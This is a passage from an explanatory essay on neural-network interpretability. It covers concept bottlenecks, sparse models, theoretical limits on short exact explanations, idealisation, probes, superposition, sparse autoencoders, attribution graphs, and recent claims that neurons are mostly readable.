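Without corrections, the bottleneck's effect on accuracy depended on the task and the training. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models had slightly smaller errors than the standard network. The other task was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs, which the bottleneck networks did using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The standard network misidentified about 17.5% of the photographs. A bottleneck network misidentified about 24% when the researchers trained its two stages separately, and about 19.9% when they trained them together.

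The first stage is still an ordinary neural network, so a reader learns that it detected a bone spur but not how. The concept values may also carry information beyond what their names describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a network outputs 0.8 for bone spurs when the arthritis is mild and 0.9 when it is severe. Both values mean "spur present", but the second stage can infer the severity from the difference, even if the network is always right about spurs. A radiologist who changed the value to correct a mistake about the spur would also change this information about severity.

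*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind, task leakage, by the condition

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, Ĉ is the network's value for a concept, C is the true value and Y is the correct answer. A concept's value can also leak information about other concepts. High accuracy on the concepts doesn't rule out either kind, so *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a comparison. It takes the concepts least related to the answer and checks whether the network's values for them predict the answer better than the true values do. If so, the network's values contain something extra.

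One remedy is to train the concepts separately and round each value to yes or no before passing it on. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) states that such a model by definition cannot leak. It also reports that models that pass on graded values leak more when training puts less weight on getting the concepts right. Koh and colleagues gave the concepts little weight when they trained both stages of the bird network together, so leakage may account for some of its better accuracy. But rounding may lower accuracy, because a fixed list of concepts may omit something the task requires. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives such omissions as one reason bottlenecks often reduce accuracy.

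More recent image models use a written caption as the bottleneck. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that adding one suitable concept to the caption raised accuracy from 60.6% to 72.8% on the flower species that its classifier most often got wrong. This result shows that the classifier responds to the words in the caption, but it is weaker evidence about how people could correct the classifier in practice, because the researchers used the right answer to choose the concept.

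For images, then, readable concepts need not cost much accuracy, but a network that uses them is only partly readable.

### Networks with few connections

Another approach restricts a model's connections without choosing its concepts in advance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. A unit with few connections is less able to take part in many unrelated calculations.

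The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task when they froze everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well overall. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers deleted the circuit and kept the rest of the network, so the network depended on the circuit.

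The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average, and used this to predict a fault they had not yet seen. The full model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability, which shows that the explanation was useful beyond the network they had studied.

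Researchers chose three circuits to interpret by hand, partly because they looked simple, and interpreting each one took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since reported that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. This is progress towards Lipton's decomposability, but it does not make a whole language model simulatable.

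Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable systems. They hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for the same circuits in dense models. They acknowledge that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

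### Larger readable language models

In *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company Guide Labs announced a language model that applies the concept approach at a larger scale, with 8 billion parameters. The company claims it can trace every word or word fragment the model produces to the preceding text, to concepts people can understand and to training data. It also says the model performs in the range of others trained on two to seven times as much data. A technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes the model as a bottleneck that adds up the contributions of its more than 100,000 concepts. Each concept may have a clear name, but nobody could hold them all in mind, so Lipton's point about large linear models applies here too.

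Guide Labs' announcement of the paper (2026) reports that readability and ability improved together as the company increased training computation about a thousandfold, although developers usually assume that more readable models are less capable. These are a developer's claims about its own product. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares several concept-based designs, including Steerling's, but only in small versions, with about 5 to 10 million parameters. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey from January 2026, found that models built to be readable typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks.

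Guide Labs appears to have trained the internal activations of *Steerling-8B* to match labelled concepts. A forum post about the model raises a more basic doubt, suggesting that the labels could look right even if the concepts don't affect what the model writes. Researchers could test this by changing a concept's activation and checking how the text changes, and Guide Labs says that users can already strengthen or suppress concepts. It would take many more such experiments to show that the names predict the effects for most of the 100,000 concepts, and that little else influences the output.

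## Can an explanation be both short and exact, and does it need to be?

The four-line rule list for predicting reoffending is its own exact explanation. Nobody has managed to describe a large language model so briefly, and Suzuki and Wang (2026) argue in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that nobody can. They claim that four conditions can never hold together: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret its explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. They prove this as an inequality, so how much it shows depends on how they measure each condition.

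### The inequality

Suzuki and Wang measure performance by perplexity, a standard score for language models. It is 1 divided by the probability that the model gave to the right output. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is called surprise and is measured in bits. If a model gives the right output a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and the surprise is 3 bits. Surprise adds up over a text, so 500 words that each had a probability of 1/4 come to 1,000 bits.

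For the environment, they use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. One line of code can print "01" a million times, so that string has low complexity despite its length. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. In the theorem, the program also receives the input, so the measure includes only the information in the output that isn't already in the input.

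By their definition, an explanation has complete fidelity if a program chosen in advance can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. They assume that an explanation must be short for people to interpret it, but they do not try to define interpretability further.

The inequality is

−log₂ Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Here x is the input, y is the right output and Q(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to it. The explanation e describes the model's behaviour on this input and has |e| characters, each taking at most L bits. C(y | x) is the complexity of the output given the input, and c is a constant, the same for every model and input. In words, the negative log of Q(y | x), plus the encoded length of an exact explanation and a small logarithmic term, is at least the complexity of the output, up to a constant.

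Suppose an output has a complexity of 10,000 bits, the model's surprise is 1,000 bits, and each character takes 7 bits. If we ignore the constant, the explanation and the logarithmic term have to supply the remaining 9,000 bits. The logarithmic term is about 26 bits, so the explanation needs about 1,280 characters for this one input.

The proof uses the explanation to compress the output. Anyone with an exact explanation can calculate the probabilities of all possible outputs and assign shorter codes to the likelier ones. The code for the actual output is then about as long as the output's surprisal under the model. Together, the explanation and the code reconstruct the output, so their combined length can't be less than the output's Kolmogorov complexity, apart from a logarithmic term. That term counts the extra bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

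### What the inequality rules out

An explanation of 1,280 characters is short enough to read in about a minute, at the average of 238 words a minute that Suzuki and Wang cite for nonfiction. Whatever numbers are chosen, the inequality never requires the explanation for one input to be much longer than the output. This is because a program can always produce an output by containing it, so the output's complexity can't be much greater than its length. For the loan network, whose output is a single score, the minimum length is close to zero. It could be greater for an image generator. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes up about 25 million bits, and an explanation of that size would take more than 40 hours to read.

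An explanation of a whole model has to cover every input, and applying the same proof to many outputs at once gives a stronger result. For example, a model might correctly give the telephone numbers of a million people, each with seven random digits. One number has a complexity of only 23 bits, but the million numbers together have about 23 million. Because the model is always right, its surprise is zero, so an exact explanation needs at least 3.3 million characters, about the length of *War and Peace*. Language models have also learned many unrelated facts, which suggests that an exact explanation of a language model would be very long.

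Suzuki and Wang think nobody could interpret an explanation that long, whatever it contained. They point out that a model's code and weights already explain it exactly, but that even a small model, with a billion 16-bit weights, would take about four years to read day and night. They add that the explanation could not be repetitive enough to be easy to follow, because a short program could then replace it, and the inequality rules out short replacements too.

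The telephone directory is a better objection. It has no pattern that would let us shorten it, and nobody could take it all in, but anyone can use it because people only look up the entry they need. Lipton made a similar point about decision trees, where one case may take a short path through a very large tree. An explanation has to be short for a person to grasp it as a whole, but she can use a long one if she only needs a small part of it at a time.

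The constant can also matter, because it depends on the program that reads the explanation, and Suzuki and Wang do not estimate its size. Suppose a model recites a Shakespeare sonnet word for word. An exact explanation has to fix every word, so it would seem to need about as many bits as the compressed poem. But if the reading program already contains Shakespeare's works, "Sonnet 18" is enough. The theorem still holds, because a longer reading program makes the constant larger and the bound weaker. Human listeners are more like the program that already contains the poem. As Miller found, people fit their explanations to what the listener already believes, which is partly why everyday explanations can be so short.

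### Complexity that is only chance

Some complexity comes from chance and needs no explanation. A record of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin has a complexity of about 10,000 bits. The best possible model for predicting the tosses gives heads and tails a probability of one half each time, so its surprise is also 10,000 bits, and the inequality sets no minimum length for the explanation. "Both sides are equally likely every time" is a short and exact explanation of this model. "Good performance" in the theorem therefore has to mean low surprise in absolute terms, which no model can reach in some environments.

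Suzuki and Wang prove that surprise does not always account for the complexity in this way. Their example is an environment with only one possible output, a long string that no short program can produce. A model that always gives this string has no surprise, but an exact explanation of it must contain all the information in the string. Choosing a longer string widens the gap between surprise and complexity, without limit.

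This shows that such environments exist, but not that ordinary language is one of them. Text contains both fixed details, such as the spelling of a name, and choices nobody could predict. If the model's surprise in the earlier example were 9,900 bits instead of 1,000, about 13 characters of explanation would satisfy the inequality.

We can't measure how much of the complexity of language is chance, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suzuki and Wang accept this and argue from history that perhaps no short program can generate good text, since nobody could do it by computer until large language models arrived. That is some evidence, but people can overlook short programs. The digits of π look random, yet a short program can print all 70,000 digits of the memorisation record that Suzuki and Wang cite as an example of the limits of human memory.

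Accepting a tiny loss of performance may also make a short and exact explanation possible. Suzuki and Wang describe an environment that follows a simple rule except for a very small shift in the probabilities of two outputs. One of those outputs can only be described at great length, so a full description of the environment must also be long. A model that ignores the shift performs almost perfectly and can be explained exactly in a few words. Suzuki and Wang use this case to show why they measure the complexity of outputs rather than of the environment's probabilities. The case is also encouraging for anyone who, like Rudin, would rather build a simple model than explain a complex one.

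The theorem's main restriction is that it covers only complete fidelity. An explanation whose probabilities were wrong by one part in a billion would fail the definition, and Suzuki and Wang leave partial fidelity to future research. The theorem also does not cover statements that are exactly true of part of the model's behaviour, such as "Anna would lose her loan if she lost her job." Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts that matter for a given application, and advise AI regulators to assume that explanations will be incomplete.

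### Comparing explanations with the model

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, had reached a similar conclusion by comparing the explanation with the model instead of the environment. The paper starts from the finding that too much information overwhelms people, which limits how long a useful explanation can be. Because models keep growing, explanations have to leave out more and more detail. Suppose that people can cope with 1,000 characters, or 7,000 bits. At 16 bits a weight, the loan network's weights take up about 28 times as much space as the explanation, and those of a language model with 8 billion weights take up about 18 million times as much.

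The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how much there is to explain. Sarkar mentions the hypothesis that a large network contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. He also points out that physicists can describe a flowing liquid with equations that ignore its molecules. Sarkar concludes that explanations will probably not keep up with the growing complexity of models, but that this is less of a problem than it seems. For example, an employee can adequately explain why she was late by saying that her bus was cancelled and she had to walk, without describing what her neurons did.

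*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures a model's complexity not by counting weights but by the Kolmogorov complexity of the function it computes, which is the length of the shortest program that computes that function. Rao defines an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, much like a surrogate, and proves that if the explanation's complexity is lower than the model's by more than a constant, the two must differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model, so the model would be no more complex than the explanation.

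The result is true almost by definition, and it is quite weak, because the one input on which the explanation and the model differ might be an applicant who will never exist. The theorem also doesn't rule out short, exact explanations of networks that compute something simple in a complicated way. A network that has learned modular addition may have thousands of weights, but "the remainder of a + b after division by n" describes its outputs exactly.

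Rao also estimates how quickly explanations grow as the acceptable error shrinks. If a model's output changes only gradually with its inputs, an explanation can divide the possible inputs into boxes and list one output for each box. Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1, the output changes by no more than the distance between two sets of inputs, and an error of 0.1 is acceptable. The list then needs 64 boxes for two inputs and more than 10²⁷ for 20. These figures are upper limits, because a much shorter description than a list of boxes may exist. Rao also claims a lower limit for every function of this kind, but a function that always gives the same output is a counterexample, because a single number describes it exactly.

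Rao's most discouraging claim is about random yes-or-no functions. A function with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible cases, and Rao claims that if its outputs are random, almost any explanation shorter than the full table of answers would be wrong in at least a quarter of them. This is too strong, because an explanation that copied three quarters of the table and answered "no" in all other cases would be wrong only about one time in eight. The proof does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. But a trained network is not a random table, and it can only do well on new cases if there are patterns to learn.

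Rao concludes that no regulation can allow unrestricted AI capabilities and also ensure interpretable explanations with negligible error. But regulators rarely need an explanation of everything a model does. An answer to the bank regulator's question about districts, for example, can be much simpler than the network. Rao likewise argues that explanations restricted to a relevant range of inputs can be much simpler and still accurate.

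### Which details are worth their length?

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats the choice between short and accurate explanations as a matter of degree. It distinguishes three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, its length given some background knowledge, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures may rank explanations differently. "The network measures creditworthiness" mentions only one thing, but defining creditworthiness as this network measures it might take pages. A short program for π is little help to someone who wants the thousandth digit and has no computer.

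They then combine accuracy and complexity in a score:

score = log(probability of the observations, given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

An explanation is "hard to vary" if no small change to it would raise the score. If an exception to a rule takes 200 bits to state, it is worth including when it makes the observations more than 200 bits less surprising. The score has an upper limit because the sum of surprise and length cannot be less than the complexity of the observations, which follows from the argument behind Suzuki and Wang's inequality.

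The score is a reasonable guide for scientists choosing between theories of a network. But it counts every bit of error equally, whether or not it affects what the person asking wants to know. An exception that applies to one applicant in 10,000 may add little to the score, even when that applicant is the person asking.

### Falsehoods that help people understand

People who design explanations face the same choice. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), using fake-review detection as its example, contrasts faithful explanations that nobody can use with user-friendly ones that have little to do with what the model did. Scientific practice suggests a middle way, because scientists often explain things with idealisations, which are deliberate falsehoods.

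The standard example is the ideal gas. Physicists pretend that the molecules of a gas take up no space and do not attract one another. This gives the law

PV = nRT

where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. Both assumptions are false of every real gas. For ordinary air, though, the law is accurate to within a fraction of one per cent, and the model explains why squeezing air into half the space doubles its pressure: the molecules hit the walls twice as often.

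Idealising is different from leaving out detail. A model that doesn't mention the size of the molecules is incomplete, while one that sets their size to zero is false. Sarkar also distinguishes incomplete models from incorrect ones, and argues that both can be useful.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such assumptions felicitous falsehoods. In a 2017 book, she argues that they are a proper part of scientific understanding, not just stopgaps until scientists find the truth. An ideal gas displays a feature that real gases share, and it is "true enough" if the remaining differences are negligible for the purpose. In a book on idealisation from the same year, Angela Potochnik argues that science aims at understanding, which people gain by grasping causal patterns. Every event is part of many patterns, so scientists treat it as simpler than it is to bring out the pattern that interests them.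 Someone with a different interest may need a different model with different falsehoods.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude idealisations from research on the inside of networks, but Will Fleisher welcomes them in a 2022 paper on understanding and explainable AI. He responds to what he calls the rationalisation objection, that methods like LIME produce only rationalisations because they build a second system, a surrogate, that works quite differently from the network. Fleisher answers that scientific models also work differently from the things they represent, and that people can still gain genuine understanding from them. He considers a surrogate an idealised model of the network.

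LIME's surrogate treats the effects of the inputs as if they simply added up. This did no harm in the experiment with wolves and huskies, but it does in Anna's case, because her two loan models differ only in how they combine a job and collateral. The same falsehood can therefore help one person and mislead another, so Fleisher's defence has to be made case by case.

Accurate predictions do not show that an idealisation is good. Sarkar gives the example of epicycles. For centuries, astronomers who believed that the planets went round the Earth used these circles upon circles to predict the planets' movements very accurately. An ideal gas resembles a real one in that the pressure in both comes from molecules hitting the walls, but nothing that moves the planets corresponds to an epicycle. A surrogate that uses race to imitate a risk model that does not use race is more like an epicycle than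 an ideal gas. Elgin's account would exclude it, because it displays a feature that the risk model lacks.

### Who has to know what is false?

Physicists know which assumptions about the ideal gas are false and when to stop using them. For example, they would not rely on the ideal gas law for carbon dioxide at 20 °C and about 57 times atmospheric pressure, where the attraction between its molecules turns it into a liquid. Anna has no such knowledge about her list of job and collateral. One can therefore object to Fleisher that an idealisation only helps people who know what it falsifies. In her 2024 paper on separating idealisation from deception, Emily Sullivan agrees with him that falsehood itself is not the problem, but finds that the leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations do not yet succeed as idealisations.

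The objection is too strict if it applies to everyone who receives an explanation. A schoolchild who believes that molecules have no size can still learn from the ideal gas model why a tyre gets harder as it warms up. She can rely on the model because physicists have established its limits and her teacher has picked an example within them. Somebody has to know which of the model's assumptions are false, but that can be the person explaining.

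The bank can find out what a surrogate gets wrong without knowing how the network really works, just as experimenters could measure how far real gases depart from the ideal law without following any single molecule. This answers a harder version of the objection, which is that anyone who knew what the surrogate falsifies would already understand the network and not need the surrogate. The bank can run its model on altered versions of Anna's application and see whether the surrogate would lead her to a false conclusion. It has to check the particular conclusion she is likely to draw, since the surrogate's overall error was the same for both of her models.

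The bank can do this because it knows what Anna is likely to ask. A company that publishes one explanation of a language model for millions of users does not know what each will conclude from it, so it cannot check in advance which simplifications will mislead them.

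## Do the parts of a neural network match human concepts?

When a bank tells an applicant that its network considers her overindebted, or a company says its language model can recognise sarcasm, they are using human concepts to describe a network. These descriptions are accurate only if something inside the network corresponds to the concepts. Some researchers start with a concept and search the network for it, while others start with a part of the network and try to work out what it responds to.

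### Searching for a known concept

The usual tool for the first kind of search is a probe, which reads a quantity from a network's activations. To look for age in the loan network, the engineer would run it on applicants whose ages she knows and fit a formula such as

predicted age = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where the h's are activations in one layer, and the w's and b are numbers she fits. If the formula also works for applicants she did not use to fit it, the activations carry information about age.

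The network may not use the information that a probe finds. Suppose its risk score is the sum of two activations, h₁ + h₂, while their difference, h₁ − h₂, happens to equal the applicant's age in decades. For an applicant with activations of 6 and 2, the score is 8 and the probe correctly gives an age of 40. If an engineer raises the first activation by 1 and lowers the second by 1, the probe gives an age of 60, but the score is still 8.

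A probe can also learn a distinction that the network never made. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave each word in a vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. A probe that was itself a small neural network predicted these labels almost as well as it predicted real parts of speech.

Been Kim and colleagues at Google proposed a method in 2018 that also measures whether a network's output depends on a concept. To test whether an image network relies on stripes to recognise zebras, they would collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, record the activations for both, and fit a boundary between the two groups. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction that leads straight across the boundary to the striped side. For each picture of a zebra, they then calculate

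sensitivity = ∇score · v

where ∇score lists how much the zebra score changes with each activation. A positive result means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the score. The method reports the share of zebra pictures with a positive result, and compares it with the share for vectors fitted to random groups of pictures.

In the loan example, the vector for age would ideally be (1, −1), and the sensitivity would correctly be 1 − 1 = 0. But the vector depends on the examples. If the older applicants in the engineer's sample also had larger debts, and h₁ + h₂ increases with debt, the boundary might give the vector (1.2, −0.8) instead. The sensitivity would then be 0.4, and she might wrongly conclude that the network penalises age. To avoid this mistake, she has to change age and debt separately, either in the input or, as in the tests for causal abstraction, inside the network.

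OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a concept that passed a test of this kind. A visual map of what an image network's neurons jointly represent suggested that the network associated woks with noodles. Researchers then fooled the network 45% of the time by adding noodles to the corner of other pictures. This is good evidence that the network used noodles to tell woks from frying pans. It also shows a limit of probes, since few people would have thought to train one for noodles.

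### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers who start from the network often begin with its single units, or neurons. Some have a clear meaning. *Curve Detectors* examines neurons that respond to curves in particular orientations in InceptionV1, an image network Google developed in 2014. To find out whether these neurons also respond to things unrelated to curves, the researchers looked at images that activated them weakly as well as strongly. The images that activated them weakly showed things that resemble curves, such as edges and angles, so any unrelated responses would have to be rare.

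Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, also in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons that respond to both poetry and dice. In a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If a neuron like this raised an applicant's risk score, the engineer could not tell from its activation which meaning was responsible.

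The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, a pattern of activations across several neurons, and the directions overlap slightly.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. We can plot the two activations as a point on a sheet of paper, and draw the concepts as five arrows of length 1 from the centre, 72° apart, with "apple" between "dog" and "heart". The next layer reads a concept by measuring how far the point lies along its arrow. If only "dog" is present, the reading is 1 for "dog" and 0.31 (cos 72°) for "apple", which the network can filter out as too weak. If "dog" and "heart" are both present, their arrows add up to a point where the reading is 0.62 for "apple" and only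 0.19 each for "dog" and "heart".

Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. It also becomes much easier with more neurons. Two random directions among 1,000 neurons typically overlap by only about 0.03, so those neurons can represent far more than 1,000 features with little interference.

However, a network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. Two neurons may hold different mixtures of the same two concepts. Since there are only as many concepts as neurons, rotating the axes can separate the concepts, as in the network that adds three numbers.

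### Rebuilding activations from a list of features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such directions without naming any concepts in advance. It learns a long list of features, often many times longer than the list of neurons, and rebuilds each set of activations h from a few of them:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here each d is a feature's direction, each f is the strength of that feature for the present input (never below zero), b is a constant and ĥ is the rebuilt version of h. In the original design, training minimises

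loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many features or activating them strongly. As with LIME, researchers give up some fidelity to get something they can read.

With five arrows on a sheet of paper, the point for "dog" can be rebuilt exactly from the "dog" arrow at strength 1, or from the arrows on either side of it at strength 1.62 each. The penalty is smaller for the first option, because its strengths add up to 1 instead of 3.24. But the penalty also makes the strengths too low. If λ is 0.1, the loss is lowest when "dog" has a strength of 0.95, because lowering it from 1 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. A lone feature with a true strength below 0.05 disappears. Some later designs limit the number of active features instead, which avoids this shrinkage but still leaves some features out.

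The part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct can matter a great deal. In 2024, OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When OpenAI replaced the model's activations with the reconstructed ones, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computation.

The penalty can also affect what a feature covers. David Chanin and colleagues found in 2024 that a feature for words beginning with a particular letter responded to most of them but not all. A more specific feature, for one of the missed words, had absorbed the information about its first letter. Using one feature incurs a smaller penalty than using two, so training the sparse autoencoder favored this result even if the language model represented the word and its first letter separately. Someone who saw that the general feature was inactive could wrongly conclude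 that the model had not represented the letter.

Some features affect what a model writes. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when researchers strengthened it far beyond its usual range, the model claimed to be the bridge. Experiments in which people judged images suggest that learned features are more useful than single neurons for understanding image networks.

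However, sparse autoencoders also find apparently meaningful features in language models with random weights, perhaps because text already has structure that a random network partly preserves. The usual summary scores are often too crude to show whether a feature reflects something the model learned. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple methods on AxBench, a set of tests for finding and controlling concepts in language models. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions this result when discussing criticism of the field.

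### Putting a feature into words

A sparse autoencoder returns numbered features, which somebody then has to name. Because there may be millions, researchers usually show a language model some passages that activate a feature and ask it for a short label. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, has two such labels for feature 9731 in an early layer of GPT-2 small. GPT-3.5 Turbo described the feature as "words related to cleaning or clearing", which would include "wash", while GPT-4o mini described it as instances of the word "clean" or its variations, which would not.

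To score a label, researchers can give it to a language model that has not seen the activations and ask it to predict them word by word. They then calculate the share of the variance that the predictions explain:

score = 1 − Σ (actual − predicted)² ÷ Σ (actual − average)²

Suppose that in a passage of ten words, the feature's activation is 10 on "clean", 4 on "wash" and 0 on the rest. From the narrow label, the model might predict 10 for "clean" and 0 for everything else, which gives a score of 83%. From the broad label, it might predict 10 for both words, which gives 63%. But if the test is only to identify which words activate the feature, the prediction from the broad label is correct for all ten words, while the one from the narrow label is wrong about "wash". Which label is better depends on whether the user needs to know how strongly the feature activates or only whether it does.

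The choice of passages also matters. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that a neuron in the language model BERT could seem to stand for one concept in one collection of texts and a different concept in another. If the bank labelled a feature using only approved applications, the label might be wrong for refused ones.

Labelling therefore adds a second loss of fidelity. The sparse autoencoder leaves out part of the activations, and the label then leaves out part of the feature. The label's score does not measure the first loss, because it compares the label with the feature, not with the network.

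Labels can also come from the model being studied. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported on representations inside a language model that the model can put into words. This is a demanding standard for matching a human concept, because a word for the concept must exist and the model must be able to produce it. But a concept that the model can name may still play no part in a given answer, so an engineer would have to test separately whether it does.

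### Tracing one answer through its features

In March 2025, Anthropic published attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features affect one another as a model answers a single prompt. To make one, researchers first train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate what certain layers compute, using features instead of neurons. They run this simplified model on the prompt and add corrections wherever it departs from the original. Then they calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection between them. Finally, they remove the weak connections and group features with similar meanings.

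One graph traced how the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which led to the answer, Austin, though there was also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This supports the label "Texas", since it is what one would expect if Texas was a real step in the computation.

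Anthropic's researchers estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, so a typical graph may be less clear. Without the corrections, the simplified model chose the same next word as the original in only about half of tested cases. The corrections make the outputs match but have no labels, so they leave part of the computation unexplained. The graphs also do not explain how the model decides which earlier words to draw on, which is a large part of what language models do. Understanding one graph took a few hours, even for a short prompt.

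Also in March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on an attempt to use sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in prompts to a language model. Ordinary probes on the raw activations worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. Probes that could use only a few of the sparse autoencoder's features did worse on those new kinds of prompt. The team became less optimistic about sparse autoencoders and then gave research on them a lower priority.

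In December 2025, Neel Nanda and others on the team argued for a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers choose problems that matter for AI safety, measure progress on concrete tasks, and use the simplest method that works. This approach puts less emphasis on completely reverse-engineering a network. The test on harmful prompts suits it, but the test also favours probes, because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and had labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder is more useful to someone who does not know what to look for.

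### Are the neurons readable after all?

Sparse autoencoders are only necessary if neurons are too muddled to study directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues questioned that premise in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026). They found that circuits made of neurons were as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, and traced circuits of about 100 neurons.

Nick Cammarata made a much bolder claim on 15 October 2026. Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, had helped to publicise the cat-and-car neuron in 2020. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and others misread the classic evidence for superposition. He now describes the neuron as a detector of V shapes. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes him as saying that he had seen the pictures hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what they had in common.

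Once we know that cats and cars both activate a neuron, we can easily find something they share, so the new label has to predict other cases. Researchers had already considered this. *What are polysemantic neurons* argues that a neuron for "sleekness" should also respond to snakes and ferrets, and reports that experiments on neurons like this one found only cats and cars. Cammarata's label does better because, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V shape underlies both, so the old description was incomplete rather than false.

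Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's response spreads during training to related patterns, and then to patterns related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The meanings are related, but someone who saw only the first and last would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

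He also blames the design of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after he applied later improvements to the architecture, without changing the network's size or training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, he found neurons that represented broader concepts, rather than several unrelated ones. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. This is evidence, at least in this family of networks, against the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron whenever they have too few neurons.

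Neurons in many recent language models can have strong negative as well as strong positive activations, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles (not neurons) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his estimate that, in the older GPT-2 XL, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of that model's neurons interpretable.

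| Share | Model and year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons with a short label that explained more than half the variance in their activations |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Sampled neurons judged to have one main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles judged to have one main job, often with small related offshoots |

The figures rise from 1.7% to 90%, but they come from different tests, as thezvi also points out. A neuron can fail the 2023 test and pass the later ones if its main meaning is clear but its weaker activations are hard to predict. Even the two figures for GPT-2 XL are based on different criteria. The sample of 500 is a smaller problem, since chance would probably move the estimate by no more than about four percentage points.

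Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on precise percentages, which depend partly on how many weak activations one includes. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it counts as having one job depends on whether one includes the weak responses.

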